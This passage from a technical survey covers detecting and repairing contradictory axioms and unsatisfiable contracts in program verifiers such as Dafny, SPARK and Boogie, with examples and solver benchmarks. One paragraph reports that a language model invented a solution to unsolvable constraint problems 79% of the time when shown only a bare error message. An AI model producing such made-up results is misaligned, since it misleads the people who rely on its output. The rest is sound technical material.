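Bugariu and colleagues tested the tool on 32 files with known trigger problems, then on 61 from the 2020 competition for SMT solvers. They compared it with two methods that don't use triggers: model-based quantifier instantiation (MBQI), which is an option in Z3, and Vampire, a general theorem prover for first-order logic. MBQI builds a candidate model for the formulas without quantifiers and looks for values at which the model violates an axiom.

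| Source of the files | Files | New tool | Z3 with MBQI | Vampire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, contradictory axioms | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F*, contradictory axioms | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gobra, contradictory axioms | 11 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Viper, valid proofs that fail | 15 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Competition: Spec# | 33 | 16 | 16 | 29 |
| Competition: VCC and Havoc | 14 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Competition: bit-width-independent encoding | 13 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
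| Competition: Simplify | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(F* is a programming language with a verifier, and Gobra verifies programs in Go.) The tool solved 21 of the first 32 files (65.6%) and 29 of the 61 competition files (47.5%). The first 32 files include two kinds of problem. Of the 17 contradictory axiom sets among them, the tool exposed 14, MBQI 8, and Vampire 15.

The count of 14 combines the results of five configurations, and the default one alone exposed 7. Eleven of the 17 sets came from a single verifier, and people had already found all 17 contradictions by other means, so we can't infer from these figures what share of undiscovered contradictions the tool would catch.

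When it worked, it was faster than people. Every configuration exposed one contradiction in F* in about 60 seconds, whereas it had taken two developers to diagnose the problem by hand from a bug report. One configuration exposed Gobra's faulty axioms for option types (values that may be absent) in about 13 seconds, using a term that takes the content of an absent value and wraps it again. Gobra's team had spent a week identifying some of its problems. The time limit was 600 seconds per file.

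The competition files also included an axiom that contradicts itself, among 160 formulas generated by a verifier for C. In simplified form:

$$\forall a, b, \mathit{size}.\;\; \mathit{both\_ptr}(a, b, \mathit{size}) \cdot \mathit{size} \,\le\, a - b$$

For $a = -2$, $b = -1$ and a size of 0, it implies that $0 \le -1$. Neither ordinary E-matching nor MBQI refuted it. The tool took about 7 seconds.

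Later cases, such as the inconsistency that Tomb and Joshi's core analysis revealed in Dafny's memory axioms, suggest that built-in axioms remain a risk. Using fewer axioms is one way to lower that risk. According to *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025), Dafny states all its facts about collections as axioms, even those that follow from others, because it lacks a general way to supply proved facts to the solver automatically. Verus has far fewer axioms and proves most of the other facts, which therefore can't introduce a new contradiction. Other soundness bugs are unrelated to axioms. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces several in Prusti, VerCors and the verifier Nagini to faulty translation. For example, VerCors translated the types `int` and `short` to the same type.

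### Axioms that rely on their triggers

Verifiers can't always use a prover that ignores triggers, even though Vampire did so well. Boogie's axioms for maps, for example, are inconsistent as pure logic. One of them allows storing a value in a map to produce a map of a different type, and together with the others it implies that the types of Booleans and integers are equal. Bugariu and colleagues call such axioms sound "only modulo patterns". Boogie's type checker rejects every program that would supply the terms needed for the contradiction, so E-matching never finds it. MBQI does find it, so a verifier using MBQI would accept any program whose query includes these axioms.

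A tester who tries another method can therefore get a proof of false that doesn't affect the verifier in normal use. To check, the tester can translate the term behind the contradiction back into the verifier's input language. If the type checker accepts the term, the bug is real. If it rejects the term, the axioms are safe only until someone changes the type checker, the triggers or the solver's settings.

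### How a hidden contradiction becomes active

A contradiction that the solver misses today can start to prove goals after an edit that looks harmless. The simplest such edit is a new term. Programmers add terms all the time to help proofs along. A course note, *Example of Axiomatizaton and Trigger-based rewriting*, describes a proof of insertion sort in Dafny that needed this line, where `xs` is not empty:

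```dafny
assert xs == [xs[0]] + xs[1..];
```

The assertion is only that a sequence consists of its first element and the rest. It helps because it uses functions for which Dafny has axioms. If those axioms were contradictory for these terms, adding the assertion would also make the proof succeed, and the programmer would believe the proof was valid.

Triggers can change without any edit to the program. In *Trigger Selection Strategies to Stabilize Program Verifiers*, Leino and Pit-Claudel moved trigger selection from the solver to the verifier because small changes in source code were causing large changes in verification time. This makes the selection more predictable, but a new version of the verifier can now select different triggers.

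The solver's own heuristics change too. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus switched to a newer Z3 (version 4.16.0 instead of 4.12.5), some proofs stopped working, both in Verus' own library and tests and in six projects built on Verus. Those failures were visible, so people could repair them. If a new version instead found a contradiction that the old one missed, the only sign would be proofs that succeed. Smoke tests are therefore worth repeating after every upgrade, even if all the proofs still pass.

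### What a tester can vary

Before changing anything, a tester should find out why the solver answered "unknown". Many solvers can report whether they ran out of time or had no instances left to try. If no instances were left, as with `P` above, more time won't help and the tester has to supply terms.

The easiest way to do so is to write a short test method with extreme arguments, as for `Find`, that mentions each function from the axioms. A separate method keeps these terms out of the real code, where they could disturb its proofs. Nesting makes the search difficult, because the Dafny contradiction needed function calls nested three or four levels deep, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each level. The tool by Bugariu and colleagues is open source and automates the search, but it works on solver formulas, so someone has to extract these from the verifier first.

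A looser trigger applies an axiom to more values at once, but it can cause matching loops. Splitting the axiom is safer. In the linked-list example, the claim that lengths are positive can become a separate axiom with the trigger `len(x)`, because its instances contain no new terms. Dafny's FAQ page *How do I format a string?* says that building in every obvious fact can lead to trigger loops and unstable proofs.

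A longer time limit helps when the solver is still producing instances. On 4,086 Verus queries that Shah and colleagues used for comparison, cvc5 solved 60.7% within one second, 90.5% within ten and 95.3% within sixty, so most of the benefit came in the first ten seconds. In the JavaCard project, raising the limit above two seconds revealed nothing new, while the time spent on passed tests rises almost in proportion to the limit.

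A second solver with different heuristics may find a contradiction that the first one missed. But if it doesn't, that is weaker evidence than a pass from the verifier's usual solver, as these success rates on ordinary proofs within 60 seconds suggest:

| Queries from | Z3 | cvc5 | Alt-Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | 99.8% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| F* | 97.8% | 54.9% | 59.3% |

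The comparison favors Z3, because every query came from a project that its developers had already verified with Z3. cvc5 also had to write out a checkable proof for each answer. When Z3 had to do the same, it solved only 66.5% of the Dafny queries.

MBQI and Vampire are worth trying on the axioms alone because they don't need the program to supply terms. According to Shah and colleagues, verifiers typically switch MBQI off, so the tester has to turn it on. A refutation from either can take a long time to understand. For one failing Viper proof about the largest element of an array, MBQI's refutation had 2,135 lines and Vampire's had 348, although the missing term was just `loc(a,2)`, the memory location of the array's last element.

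## Showing that axioms and contracts are consistent

To show that axioms are consistent, one has to either give a model, which is an interpretation that makes all the axioms true at once, or derive the axioms from statements one already trusts. Failing to find a contradiction does not prove that none exists, even after a thorough search with the right terms and several provers.

### The limits of consistency proofs

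Pure first-order logic has "for all" and "there exists" but no built-in numbers. A program can list every proof from a given set of axioms in this logic, because each proof is a finite text that a program can check. If the axioms are contradictory, the program eventually finds a proof of false and can stop. If they are consistent, it runs forever, and the user can never tell whether it is about to stop. No algorithm can decide consistency in general. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides for every first-order formula whether it is valid, and an algorithm for consistency would do this, since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is inconsistent.

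The problem is harder for verifiers, because their axioms usually combine built-in integers with functions whose meaning is left open. No program can even list all the contradictory sets of such axioms.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets another limit. If a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, it can't prove the statement that expresses its own consistency. Such a proof wouldn't show that the theory is consistent anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement.

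One can prove only relative consistency, meaning that if a trusted theory is consistent, it stays consistent when the new axioms are added. For the user of a verifier, the trusted theory is usually the solver's arithmetic together with the tool's own axioms, or the logic of a proof assistant. Trust in that theory has to come from elsewhere, such as a model in set theory and long use in which nobody has derived false.

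### Testing axioms on concrete values

The cheapest check is to give each function in an axiom its intended meaning and evaluate the axiom on some values. One axiom about division in the Tokeneer code amounts to this, for all integers $X$ and $Y$:

$$100 < X - 100(Y-1) \le 200 \;\Rightarrow\; Y + 1 = (X-1) \operatorname{div} 100 + 1$$

With $X = 250$ and $Y = 2$, the middle term is 150 and both sides of the equation are 3. With $X = 0$ and $Y = -1$, the middle term is 200, so the premise still holds. The left side of the equation is 0. SPARK's logic rounds division towards zero, so $-1 \operatorname{div} 100$ is 0 and the right side is $0 + 1 = 1$. The axiom therefore implies $0 = 1$.

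Because this axiom contains only built-in operations, a single value that makes it false proves it inconsistent. If an axiom also mentions a function that the verifier has no other information about, such a value shows only that the axiom is false for the intended function, and some other function might still satisfy it. Tests that pass don't prove consistency unless they cover every value, which is realistic only for small types.

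Random testing works badly if the premise is rarely true. Of the pairs $X$ and $Y$ drawn at random between $-1000$ and $1000$, only about one in 2,000 satisfies the premise above. Jackson and colleagues describe how Ahn and Denney handled this problem when testing axioms for aerospace flight code. They used an SMT solver to find values that satisfy the premise, then chose the remaining variables at random and evaluated the conclusion. The method is quick, but it works only if every function in the conclusion has a definition that a computer can evaluate.

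### Finite models

A finite model finder looks for an interpretation in which each type has only finitely many elements, so it can check a "for all" by going through every element. *Constraint Solving for Finite Model Finding in SMT Solvers* (2017) describes a version for types that have no built-in meaning. The solver builds a small candidate model and checks the quantified formulas against it. If the check fails, it looks for another candidate, with more elements if necessary.

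Suppose a specification has a type `Group` and a function `root` that maps each group to the top of its hierarchy:

```
axiom (forall g: Group :: root(root(g)) == root(g));
axiom (exists g: Group :: root(g) != g);
```

With a single group `a`, `root(a)` must be `a`, which violates the second axiom. With two groups, the finder can set `root(a) = b` and `root(b) = b`. Then `root(root(a))` and `root(root(b))` are both `b`, as the first axiom requires, and `root(a)` differs from `a`, as the second requires. This model proves the two axioms consistent, and a reviewer can check it by hand.

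The search for a model can be very fast. In *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (2010), the model finder Mace4 took 0.03 seconds to find a model of the axioms that describe a mutual exclusion protocol. In that model the protocol never reaches the forbidden state, so the axioms don't imply that it can.

Some consistent axioms have no finite model at all. Take a type `Id` of identifiers, the first identifier `firstId`, and a function `nextId` that returns the one issued after a given identifier:

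```
axiom (forall x: Id, y: Id :: nextId(x) == nextId(y) ==> x == y);
axiom (forall x: Id :: nextId(x) != firstId);
```

The first axiom makes the function injective, so different inputs have different results. The second prevents the function from returning `firstId`, so it isn't surjective. The natural numbers satisfy both axioms, with 0 as `firstId` and $x + 1$ as `nextId(x)`. But if there were only $n$ identifiers, an injective function would have $n$ different results, so one of them would be `firstId`, contradicting the second axiom. A finite model finder therefore tries one size after another without ever finding a model or stopping.

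*Coinductive Techniques for Checking Satisfiability of Generalized Nested Conditions* (2024) presents a procedure for a logic of conditions on graphs and similar structures. The procedure searches for a contradiction and a model at the same time. It eventually reports "unsatisfiable" if the condition is contradictory and returns a model if a finite one exists. If the condition has only infinite models, the procedure runs forever, so a user can't tell whether a search that is still running will ever finish.

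SMT solvers typically answer "unknown" or time out in such cases, according to *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017). The paper's method applies the axioms to only a limited set of terms, and the models it finds can grow as the limit rises. For `nextId`, the smallest models would have two elements, then three, then four, which suggests but does not prove that the natural numbers are a model of the axioms.

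A prover like Vampire can sometimes show that axioms are consistent without a finite model. It repeatedly applies fixed rules to derive new formulas from the axioms. If the rules are complete and eventually yield nothing new, and the prover has not derived false, the axioms are consistent. The usual rules derive nothing new from the two `nextId` axioms, so the prover can stop almost immediately. *Case Study* (2026) treats such finished sets of formulas as explicit models of equational theories.

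Built-in integers limit all these methods because there are infinitely many of them and they come with arithmetic. Replacing `int` with a type that has no built-in meaning can change whether the axioms are consistent. For example, the axiom that $x = y$ for all $x$ and $y$ has a model with one element, but it is false for the integers.

### Interpreting the axioms in a proof assistant

If no tool finds a model, a person can describe one in a proof assistant. This means defining every function and constant from the axioms and proving each axiom as a theorem about the definitions. For `nextId`, a few lines of Lean are enough:

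```lean
def firstId : Nat := 0
def nextId (x : Nat) : Nat := x + 1

theorem injective (x y : Nat) (h : nextId x = nextId y) : x = y :=
  Nat.succ.inj h
theorem neverFirst (x : Nat) : nextId x ≠ firstId :=
  Nat.succ_ne_zero x
```

If Lean's logic is consistent, so are the two axioms. The method works for infinite models and for axioms about integers, and it produces a proof that others can recheck. It takes more work than using a model finder because somebody has to think of the model and write the proofs, which can take days for a large set of axioms. All the axioms must also hold under the same definitions. If someone defines a function differently for each axiom, the proofs show only that each axiom is consistent by itself.

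An operation may also mean different things in the verifier and the proof assistant. Lean's integer division rounds down when the divisor is positive, so $-1$ divided by 100 is $-1$. Under that definition, the faulty division axiom from Tokeneer is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The interpretation therefore has to use the verifier's definition of division.

### Definitions and lemmas in place of axioms

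It is often better to define a new function than to describe it with axioms. An ordinary definition, such as $\mathit{double}(x) = x + x$, can't make a consistent theory inconsistent, because we can extend any model of the old axioms to a model of the new theory by giving the function its defined values.

A recursive definition needs more care, since $f(x) = f(x) + 1$ also looks like a definition and implies $0 = 1$. It is safe if every chain of recursive calls ends. Dafny demands a proof of this, so the function `Count` from *ACSL by Example*, whose axioms were contradictory, could look like this in Dafny:

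```dafny
function Count(a: int -> int, m: int, n: int, v: int): int
  decreases n - m
{
  if n <= m then 0
  else Count(a, m, n - 1, v) + (if a(n - 1) == v then 1 else 0)
}
```

The two old axioms can now become lemmas that Dafny has to prove. The one for empty sections follows directly from the definition. The one for adding a matching element at the end is still false when $n$ is smaller than $m$, but Dafny now rejects it unless it includes the premise $m \le n$.

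Smoke tests led Blanchard and colleagues to replace or justify most of the axioms in WP's logic library. The justifications in Coq, called "realizations", are interpretations of the kind described for Lean. A proved lemma can't introduce a contradiction, as long as its proof doesn't rely on the lemma itself or on other lemmas that depend on it.

Some facts, such as the range of a sensor's readings, have to remain axioms. For these a model is the best evidence of consistency.

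### An audit of SPARK axioms

Jackson and colleagues tried to find out how many existing axioms could have been lemmas. For each program unit they took the tool's axioms $S$ and the user's axioms $U = \{u_1, \dots, u_n\}$ and had the solver Z3 attempt five kinds of goals:

| Goal | Question |
|---|---|
| $S \Rightarrow \text{false}$ | Are the tool's axioms contradictory? |
| $S \land U \Rightarrow \text{false}$ | Do the user's axioms lead to a contradiction? |
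| $S \land u_i \Rightarrow \text{false}$ | Does this one axiom lead to a contradiction? |
| $S \Rightarrow u_i$ | Does this axiom already follow from the tool's axioms? |
| $S \land (U \setminus \{u_i\}) \Rightarrow u_i$ | Does it follow once the user's other axioms are added? |

A proof of the fourth goal is the most useful for showing consistency. An axiom that follows from $S$ adds no new consequences, so it can't cause a contradiction unless $S$ already contains one.

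The Tokeneer ID Station has 7,001 verification conditions and 107 user axioms. Forty of the axioms were hints for the automatic prover and should have followed from logic and arithmetic alone. Z3 derived 37 of them, and the other three were wrong: the axiom with the mistyped variable, the one about division, and a third about multiplication. According to the third, if $A \le X$, $B \le Y$ and $X \ge 0$, and at least one of $A < X$ and $B < Y$ holds, then $(B-1) \cdot X + A < X \cdot Y$. This fails for $X = A = B = 0$ and $Y = 1$, where the conclusion becomes $0 < 0$.

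Searching for contradictions directly was much less reliable. Z3 refuted the mistyped axiom only when the axiom was checked without the other five from the same unit, and only in the mode that produces unsatisfiable cores. It refuted the multiplication axiom only after Jackson and colleagues had removed the tool's own axioms. A hint that should be a theorem but can't be proved deserves a closer look even when no test finds a contradiction.

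The faulty axioms had not hidden a bug, since Z3 proved the verification conditions they were meant for without them, in tens of milliseconds. The team had written the 107 axioms for an older, weaker prover. With Z3, 50 of them were unnecessary, including all 40 hints. Removing these 50 needs no new consistency proof, because any subset of a consistent set of axioms is consistent. The 67 axioms that weren't hints describe properties of the program and its specification. They aren't meant to follow from the tool's axioms, so for most of them the audit's only evidence of consistency is that it found no contradiction.

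The industrial program with the contradictory axioms about rounding up had a very similar contradiction in its axioms about rounding down. Z3 missed it when the goal was to prove false, but found it while trying to derive an axiom about rounding to the nearest integer. The core showed that the proof did not use this conclusion, but Jackson and colleagues suspect that the conclusion led Z3 to the right values.

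### Contracts that some result can meet

A bodyless function has a contract and nothing else, so one has to show that a function with this contract could exist. Let $P(x)$ be the precondition and $Q(x, r)$ the postcondition for input $x$ and result $r$. The test is whether, for every input that meets the precondition, some result meets the postcondition:

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow \exists r.\; Q(x, r)$$

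The test matters most for functions that appear in other specifications. AdaCore explains in a blog post that GNATprove turns the contract of such a function $f$ into an axiom about all inputs:

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

Darvas and Leino (2007) point out in *Practical Reasoning About Invocations and Implementations of Pure Methods* that passing the test makes this axiom safe if the contract doesn't mention other functions of this kind. This is because, in a model of the remaining axioms, one can define $f(x)$ to be a suitable $r$ for each permitted $x$.

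A contract might require $n \ge 0$ and guarantee that the function returns an integer $r$ with $r \cdot r = n$. For $n = 4$ the result can be 2 or $-2$, and results also exist for $n = 0$, 1 and 9. But the contract fails the test because there is no result for $n = 2$. The squares of 0, 1 and $-1$ are at most 1, and the square of every other integer is at least 4.

If only program code calls the function, a call with 4 does no harm and a smoke test placed after the call passes, but a call with 2 makes every later goal provable in principle. If a specification mentions the function, the axiom covers $n = 2$ even if nothing calls the function with that value. In either case, the solver may fail to find the contradiction, because finding it requires reasoning about $r \cdot r$.

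Slides from the University of Edinburgh specify an integer square root in SPARK with a better postcondition:

$$r \cdot r \le n \;\land\; (r+1) \cdot (r+1) > n$$

For $n = 2$ the result is 1, since $1 \le 2 < 4$. In general, the largest integer whose square is at most $n$ meets both conditions. Someone who needs an exact root can keep $r \cdot r = n$ and require $n$ to be a perfect square.

For a function that changes memory, the result $r$ includes the new contents of the memory that the function may change. The contract of `incr` fails for every input because it requires the function to add 1 without changing any memory.

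Automatic provers are bad at finding the $r$. Darvas and Leino report that the prover Simplify missed even very simple ones. One could build the test into the axiom, so that the solver may use the contract only after proving that a result exists, but if it can't prove this, the contract silently has no effect. Darvas and Leino instead accept a contract if its only postcondition has a form such as `result == E` or `result <= E`, where `E` doesn't mention the result, because `E` is then a valid result. This rule rejects many good contracts, such as the usual one for the maximum of two numbers.

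*Proving Consistency of Pure Methods and Model Fields* (Leino and Middelkoop, 2009) collects several candidate results from the postcondition and has the verifier prove that at least one of them works in each case. For the maximum of $x$ and $y$, the candidates are 1, $x$ and $y$. For every input, either $x$ or $y$ is right, though neither is right for all inputs. For a result that must be greater than 4 and different from 5, the candidates are 5, 6, 1 and 2, and 6 works. Leino and Middelkoop built this into Spec#, a verifier for an extension of C#. The Spec# test suite needs 148 such checks. In more than a year of use, the candidates were good enough except for functions that have to return a non-null object.

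A rejection doesn't prove that the contract is bad. For both square-root contracts, Leino and Middelkoop's rules produce only the default candidate 1, so the check would reject the correct one too. In such a case the user can supply the result by writing a body, however slow:

```dafny
method Sqrt(n: int) returns (r: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r := 0;
  while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= n
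    invariant r >= 0 && r * r <= n
    decreases n - r * r
  { r := r + 1; }
}
```

The `decreases` clause is essential because the verifier has to prove that the loop ends. A body that never finishes can vacuously meet any contract. An AdaCore post gives the example of a function `Bad` whose body is `return Bad`. Any postcondition for this function is easy to prove, and GNATprove didn't detect the problem at the time of the post.

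Testing each contract separately isn't enough if the contracts refer to one another. Leino and Middelkoop give an example in which `n(i)` must return `p(i)` and `p(i)` must return `n(i) + 1`. Each contract passes the test if the other function may return anything, but together they imply that `n(i)` equals `n(i) + 1`. They therefore also require every call in a contract to be lower than the function itself in an order with no infinite descending chains. This still permits some mutual recursion. For example, `isEven(n)`, at position $2n$, may refer to `isOdd(n-1)`, at $2n - 1$, and `isOdd(m)`, at $2m + 1$, may refer to `isEven(m)`, at $2m$. Leino and Middelkoop prove that if all contracts pass both checks and the verifier's other axioms are consistent, adding the contracts to those axioms preserves consistency.

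### Vero's audit of joint specifications

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, apply the same idea to whole code repositories. Vero is a benchmark of 43 Lean projects in which AI agents have to write code and prove that it meets 2,705 specifications. Each specification $S$ is a condition on a complete implementation of the project's functions, so Lean can express the claim that no implementation meets it. An agent that suspects an error in the benchmark can submit a machine-checked proof of one of three claims. The first is that the project's reference implementation violates at least one specification in the full set $\mathcal{S}$:

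$$\neg \bigwedge_{S \in \mathcal{S}} S(\mathit{canonical})$$

The second is that no implementation can meet some specification $S$:

$$\neg \exists\, \mathit{impl}.\; S(\mathit{impl})$$

The third concerns a group $\mathcal{S}' \subseteq \mathcal{S}$. Each member can be met, but no implementation meets them all:

$$\Big(\forall S \in \mathcal{S}'.\; \exists\, \mathit{impl}.\; S(\mathit{impl})\Big) \;\land\; \neg \exists\, \mathit{impl}.\; \bigwedge_{S \in \mathcal{S}'} S(\mathit{impl})$$

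While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used two agents as auditors and checked every reported error by hand. They confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, as well as 6 groups of specifications that were jointly unsatisfiable. For 34 of the 38, the agent's own proof was sound as submitted. Three other proofs failed the check for forbidden axioms, so Ye and colleagues rebuilt them, and they confirmed the last defect by running code. Most of the defects were mistranslated definitions (18) or missing conditions (17). The specifications had all passed human review before release, and Ye and colleagues repaired the defects before evaluating any agents.

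One of the jointly unsatisfiable pairs of specifications is for `charToBits`, which classifies characters in Base64, a text encoding for binary data. The function returns `none` for an illegal character and `some none` for the padding character `=`, which is legal but carries no data. One specification requires `some none` for `=`, whose code is `0x3D`. The other requires `none` for every character between `9` (`0x39`) and `A` (`0x41`), a range that includes `=`. A constant function can satisfy either specification alone, but no function can satisfy both. The repair excludes `0x3D` from the range.

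In another project, three specifications about sorted keys covered every possible comparison function. An agent refuted them with a function that returns the same result for every pair. If that result is "less", for instance, a list that contains the same key twice counts as strictly sorted. Ye and colleagues added the condition that the comparison function obeys the usual laws.

For seven repaired specifications in a project about bitmasks, Ye and colleagues checked that the old counterexamples no longer worked and also proved in Lean that the reference implementation meets each specification. The implementation is therefore a model of all seven, so they are jointly consistent if Lean is consistent.

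The benchmark's ordinary results contain the same kind of evidence. An agent that solves a project completely has proved all its specifications for one implementation, which shows that they are jointly consistent. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, did this for 33 of the 43 projects, counting both the runs in which it wrote the code itself and those in which it received the reference code. Even an impractical implementation shows consistency. In a project on assigning workers to tasks at the lowest cost, GPT-5.5 replaced an efficient 409-line algorithm with a 164-line one that tries every possible assignment, which would be far too slow in practice. No agent solved the other ten projects completely, and 219 of their specifications remained unproved in every run. These may just be hard to prove, but the runs don't rule out another conflict among them.

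## Finding and repairing the statements at fault

A failed smoke test shows that the premises at one program point contradict one another, but there may be hundreds of them. To find the cause, a developer looks for the earliest point where the test fails, removes premises until only conflicting ones are left, and then compares these with what the program should do.

### The earliest failing test

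A contradiction affects everything after it on its path, so later tests on the path can fail without any further mistake. The earliest failure is therefore the one to investigate. When the test before a call passes and the test after it fails, the call may have introduced the conflict. If the premises before the call really are consistent, every conflict after it must involve something the call added, such as the called function's postcondition. The rest of the conflict can come from anywhere earlier, including the global axioms. But a passed test doesn't prove consistency, so if the called function's contract looks right, the conflict may lie entirely before the call.

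OpenJML lets the user choose which kinds of program point to test. Its documentation has a method with the precondition `i < 0` and the statement `assume i > 0` in its body. With the option `--check-feasibility=exit`, the tool reports only that no path reaches the method's exit. Testing the kinds `precondition` and `assume` as well should narrow this down to the assume statement, because the precondition alone is satisfiable. The mistake could still be in either of the two. (Cok described these tests in 2014 as a standard part of each run, but according to the current documentation they are off by default because they can take a long time.)

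### Deleting one statement at a time

The next step is to find a minimal conflict, a set of statements that is contradictory but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The simplest method is deletion. The developer removes statements one at a time, uses the solver to check whether the rest are still contradictory, and puts a statement back only if they are not.

For example, suppose a function books `n` seats in a concert hall, and a smoke test fails in its branch for groups. Five premises hold there:

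- `Capacity`, an axiom: `capacity == 100`
- `Limit`, a precondition: `n <= 8`
- `Free`, a precondition: `0 <= free <= capacity`
- `Group`, an assume statement: `n >= 10`
- `Positive`, a precondition: `n >= 1`

| Call | Removed | Still in the set | Contradictory? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Capacity` | `Limit`, `Free`, `Group`, `Positive` | yes | leave out |
| 2 | `Limit` | `Free`, `Group`, `Positive` | no | put back |
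| 3 | `Free` | `Limit`, `Group`, `Positive` | yes | leave out |
| 4 | `Group` | `Limit`, `Positive` | no | put back |
| 5 | `Positive` | `Limit`, `Group` | yes | leave out |

After five solver calls, `Limit` and `Group` remain. One pass is enough if the solver always gives a definite answer. Removing `Limit` in call 2 made the set consistent, and removing more statements can't make it contradictory again, so `Limit` doesn't need a second test.

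Deletion needs one call per statement, so starting with a smaller set saves calls. According to *Efficient MUS Extraction*, modern tools first get an unsatisfiable core, which may not be minimal, from the solver and then delete statements from it. If the core here were `Capacity`, `Limit` and `Group`, deletion would need only three calls. It also helps to delete whole axioms or contract clauses instead of the many small formulas a verifier may split them into. *Accelerated Deletion-based Extraction of Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores* calls the resulting core "high-level".

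Jackson and colleagues used deletion to find out which user axioms each SPARK proof needed, and they mention that Why3's "bisect" feature serves the same purpose. Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, added deletion to a tool that displays Dafny's proof dependencies, and compared its results with human judgments of 252 programs. Without deletion, the tool wrongly classified preconditions as necessary in 3 programs, because the solver's cores contained statements that the proofs didn't need. Adding deletion eliminated these errors. In one example, a method with the postcondition `2 == 3` verifies, and the display traces the proof to a single contradictory precondition. However, the tool can show a quantified statement as unused even when the proof needs it, so the display isn't enough to rule out a quantified axiom.

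### Divide and conquer

If two of a thousand axioms conflict, deletion needs a thousand calls. QuickXplain (Junker, 2004) removes many statements at once. It splits the set into two halves and tests the first. If the first half is contradictory by itself, the method discards the whole second half. Otherwise it keeps the first half in place while it searches the second for the statements that complete the conflict. It then keeps only those statements in place and searches the first half in the same way.

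Belov, Lynce and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Efficient MUS Extraction*, compare the number of calls for a set of $m$ statements whose largest minimal conflict has $k$ members:

| Method | Solver calls, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Deletion | $m$ |
| Divide and conquer | $k \log m$ |

Divide and conquer can find two conflicting axioms among a thousand in a few dozen calls. It has no advantage over deletion when the set is small or most of its members belong to the conflict. On the five booking premises, in the order given, QuickXplain needs seven calls if it first splits them into two and three. Most tools still use deletion, perhaps because the solver's core has already removed most of the irrelevant statements.

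### When the solver answers "unknown"

If the solver returns "unknown" after a removal, the developer has to put the statement back, because the remaining statements may be consistent. If this happens in the first call above, `Capacity` stays in, and the result is `Capacity`, `Limit` and `Group`. The solver has proved this set contradictory, but it may not be minimal.

A second pass can help because a solver sometimes finds a contradiction only when it has fewer other formulas to process, as Z3 did with one of the faulty Tokeneer axioms. But if the solver returns "satisfiable" after a statement is removed, the developer can be sure that the statement is part of the conflict.

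### Other conflicts in the same set

Deletion finds one minimal conflict, but there may be others, including smaller ones. Suppose the booking function has a sixth premise, `free == 150`, copied from a larger hall. This premise contradicts `Capacity` and `Free` together. If the developer tries removing `Capacity` first, the set stays contradictory because of `Limit` and `Group`, so `Capacity` stays out and deletion misses the second conflict. If the developer tries `Limit` first, deletion finds the second conflict and misses the first.

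One way to check for this is to remove each statement from the full set on its own and test whether the rest are consistent. Belov and colleagues prove that if the rest are consistent, the removed statement belongs to every minimal conflict. With the sixth premise, no single removal is enough, so there are at least two minimal conflicts, and no statement belongs to all of them.

Tools can also list multiple minimal conflicts. The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of statements, but Liffiton, Previti and colleagues point out that even a partial list is useful. Repairing one conflict and rerunning the smoke test is usually simpler for a developer.

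### Deciding which statement is wrong

A minimal conflict doesn't show which of its members is wrong. Removing either `Limit` or `Group` would make the smoke test pass, so the choice depends on the hall's rules:

- If the limit of eight seats applies only to individual customers, `Limit` is wrong and should be `group || n <= 8`.
- If groups start at six people, `Group` is wrong and should be `n >= 6`.
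- If nobody may book more than eight seats and a group has at least ten people, both statements are faithful and the rules themselves have to change.

In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) gave language models the same choice. The models translated scheduling and similar problems into constraints for a solver. In one case, a roster for six workers over five days was contradictory. Deleting the constraints that weren't needed for the contradiction left seven: the staffing requirement for the last day and the six caps on individual workers' shifts. The model compared these with the problem text, found that it had made the last day's requirement too strict, and relaxed it. On problems with no solution, the weaker of two models invented one 79% of the time when given a bare error message, but 7% of the time when given a list of the conflicting constraints. The benchmark had only 14 such problems,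 and the list made little difference to the stronger model.

A repair can remove the contradiction and leave the wrong statement in place. Jackson and colleagues found two conflicting axioms about rounding up. The first requires $\mathit{ceil}(x) \le x + 1$, and the second requires $\mathit{ceil}(x) \ge -k$, where $k$ is the largest representable number. Deleting the first would make the four rounding axioms consistent. But ordinary rounding satisfies the first axiom and violates the second when $x$ is well below $-k$. The right repair is to add the premise $-k \le x$ to the second axiom.

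### Repairs by cause

Often the contract is right for typical inputs but permits others for which no result exists. Dafny's function `Find` promises an index strictly between `start` and `end`, and its caller passes 0 and 1. If the search should exclude both ends, a precondition is missing:

```dafny
// before
requires start < |xs| && end < |xs|
ensures start < i < end

// after
requires start + 1 < end < |xs|
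ensures start < i < end
```

Every permitted call now has a possible result, `start + 1`. Dafny rejects the call with 0 and 1, so the error appears in the caller, where someone can fix it. Faulty axioms often need the same kind of repair. Jackson and colleagues note that the Tokeneer axiom about division should have had the premise $X \ge 1$.

If the search should include both ends, the postcondition of `Find` was too strong:

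```dafny
// after
requires start <= end < |xs|
ensures start <= i <= end
```

The premise `start <= end` is still necessary, because no index lies between 1 and 0. Dafny now accepts the call but rejects the caller's assertion that `xs[i]` is 42, since `i` could be 1 and `xs[1]` is 43.

A repair can also weaken a postcondition too much. In an example from OpenJML's documentation, the contract of `abs` guarantees only that the result isn't negative. When a caller passes a non-negative number, the verifier can't prove that the result is the same number, because the contract allows `abs(1)` to be 2.

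A wrong list of modified variables contradicts a postcondition that describes a change. OpenJML's documentation has this Java method, marked `pure`, which means that it changes nothing:

```java
// before
//@ ensures kk == \old(kk) + 1;
//@ pure
abstract public void mm();

// after
//@ modifies kk;
//@ ensures kk == \old(kk) + 1;
abstract public void mm();
```

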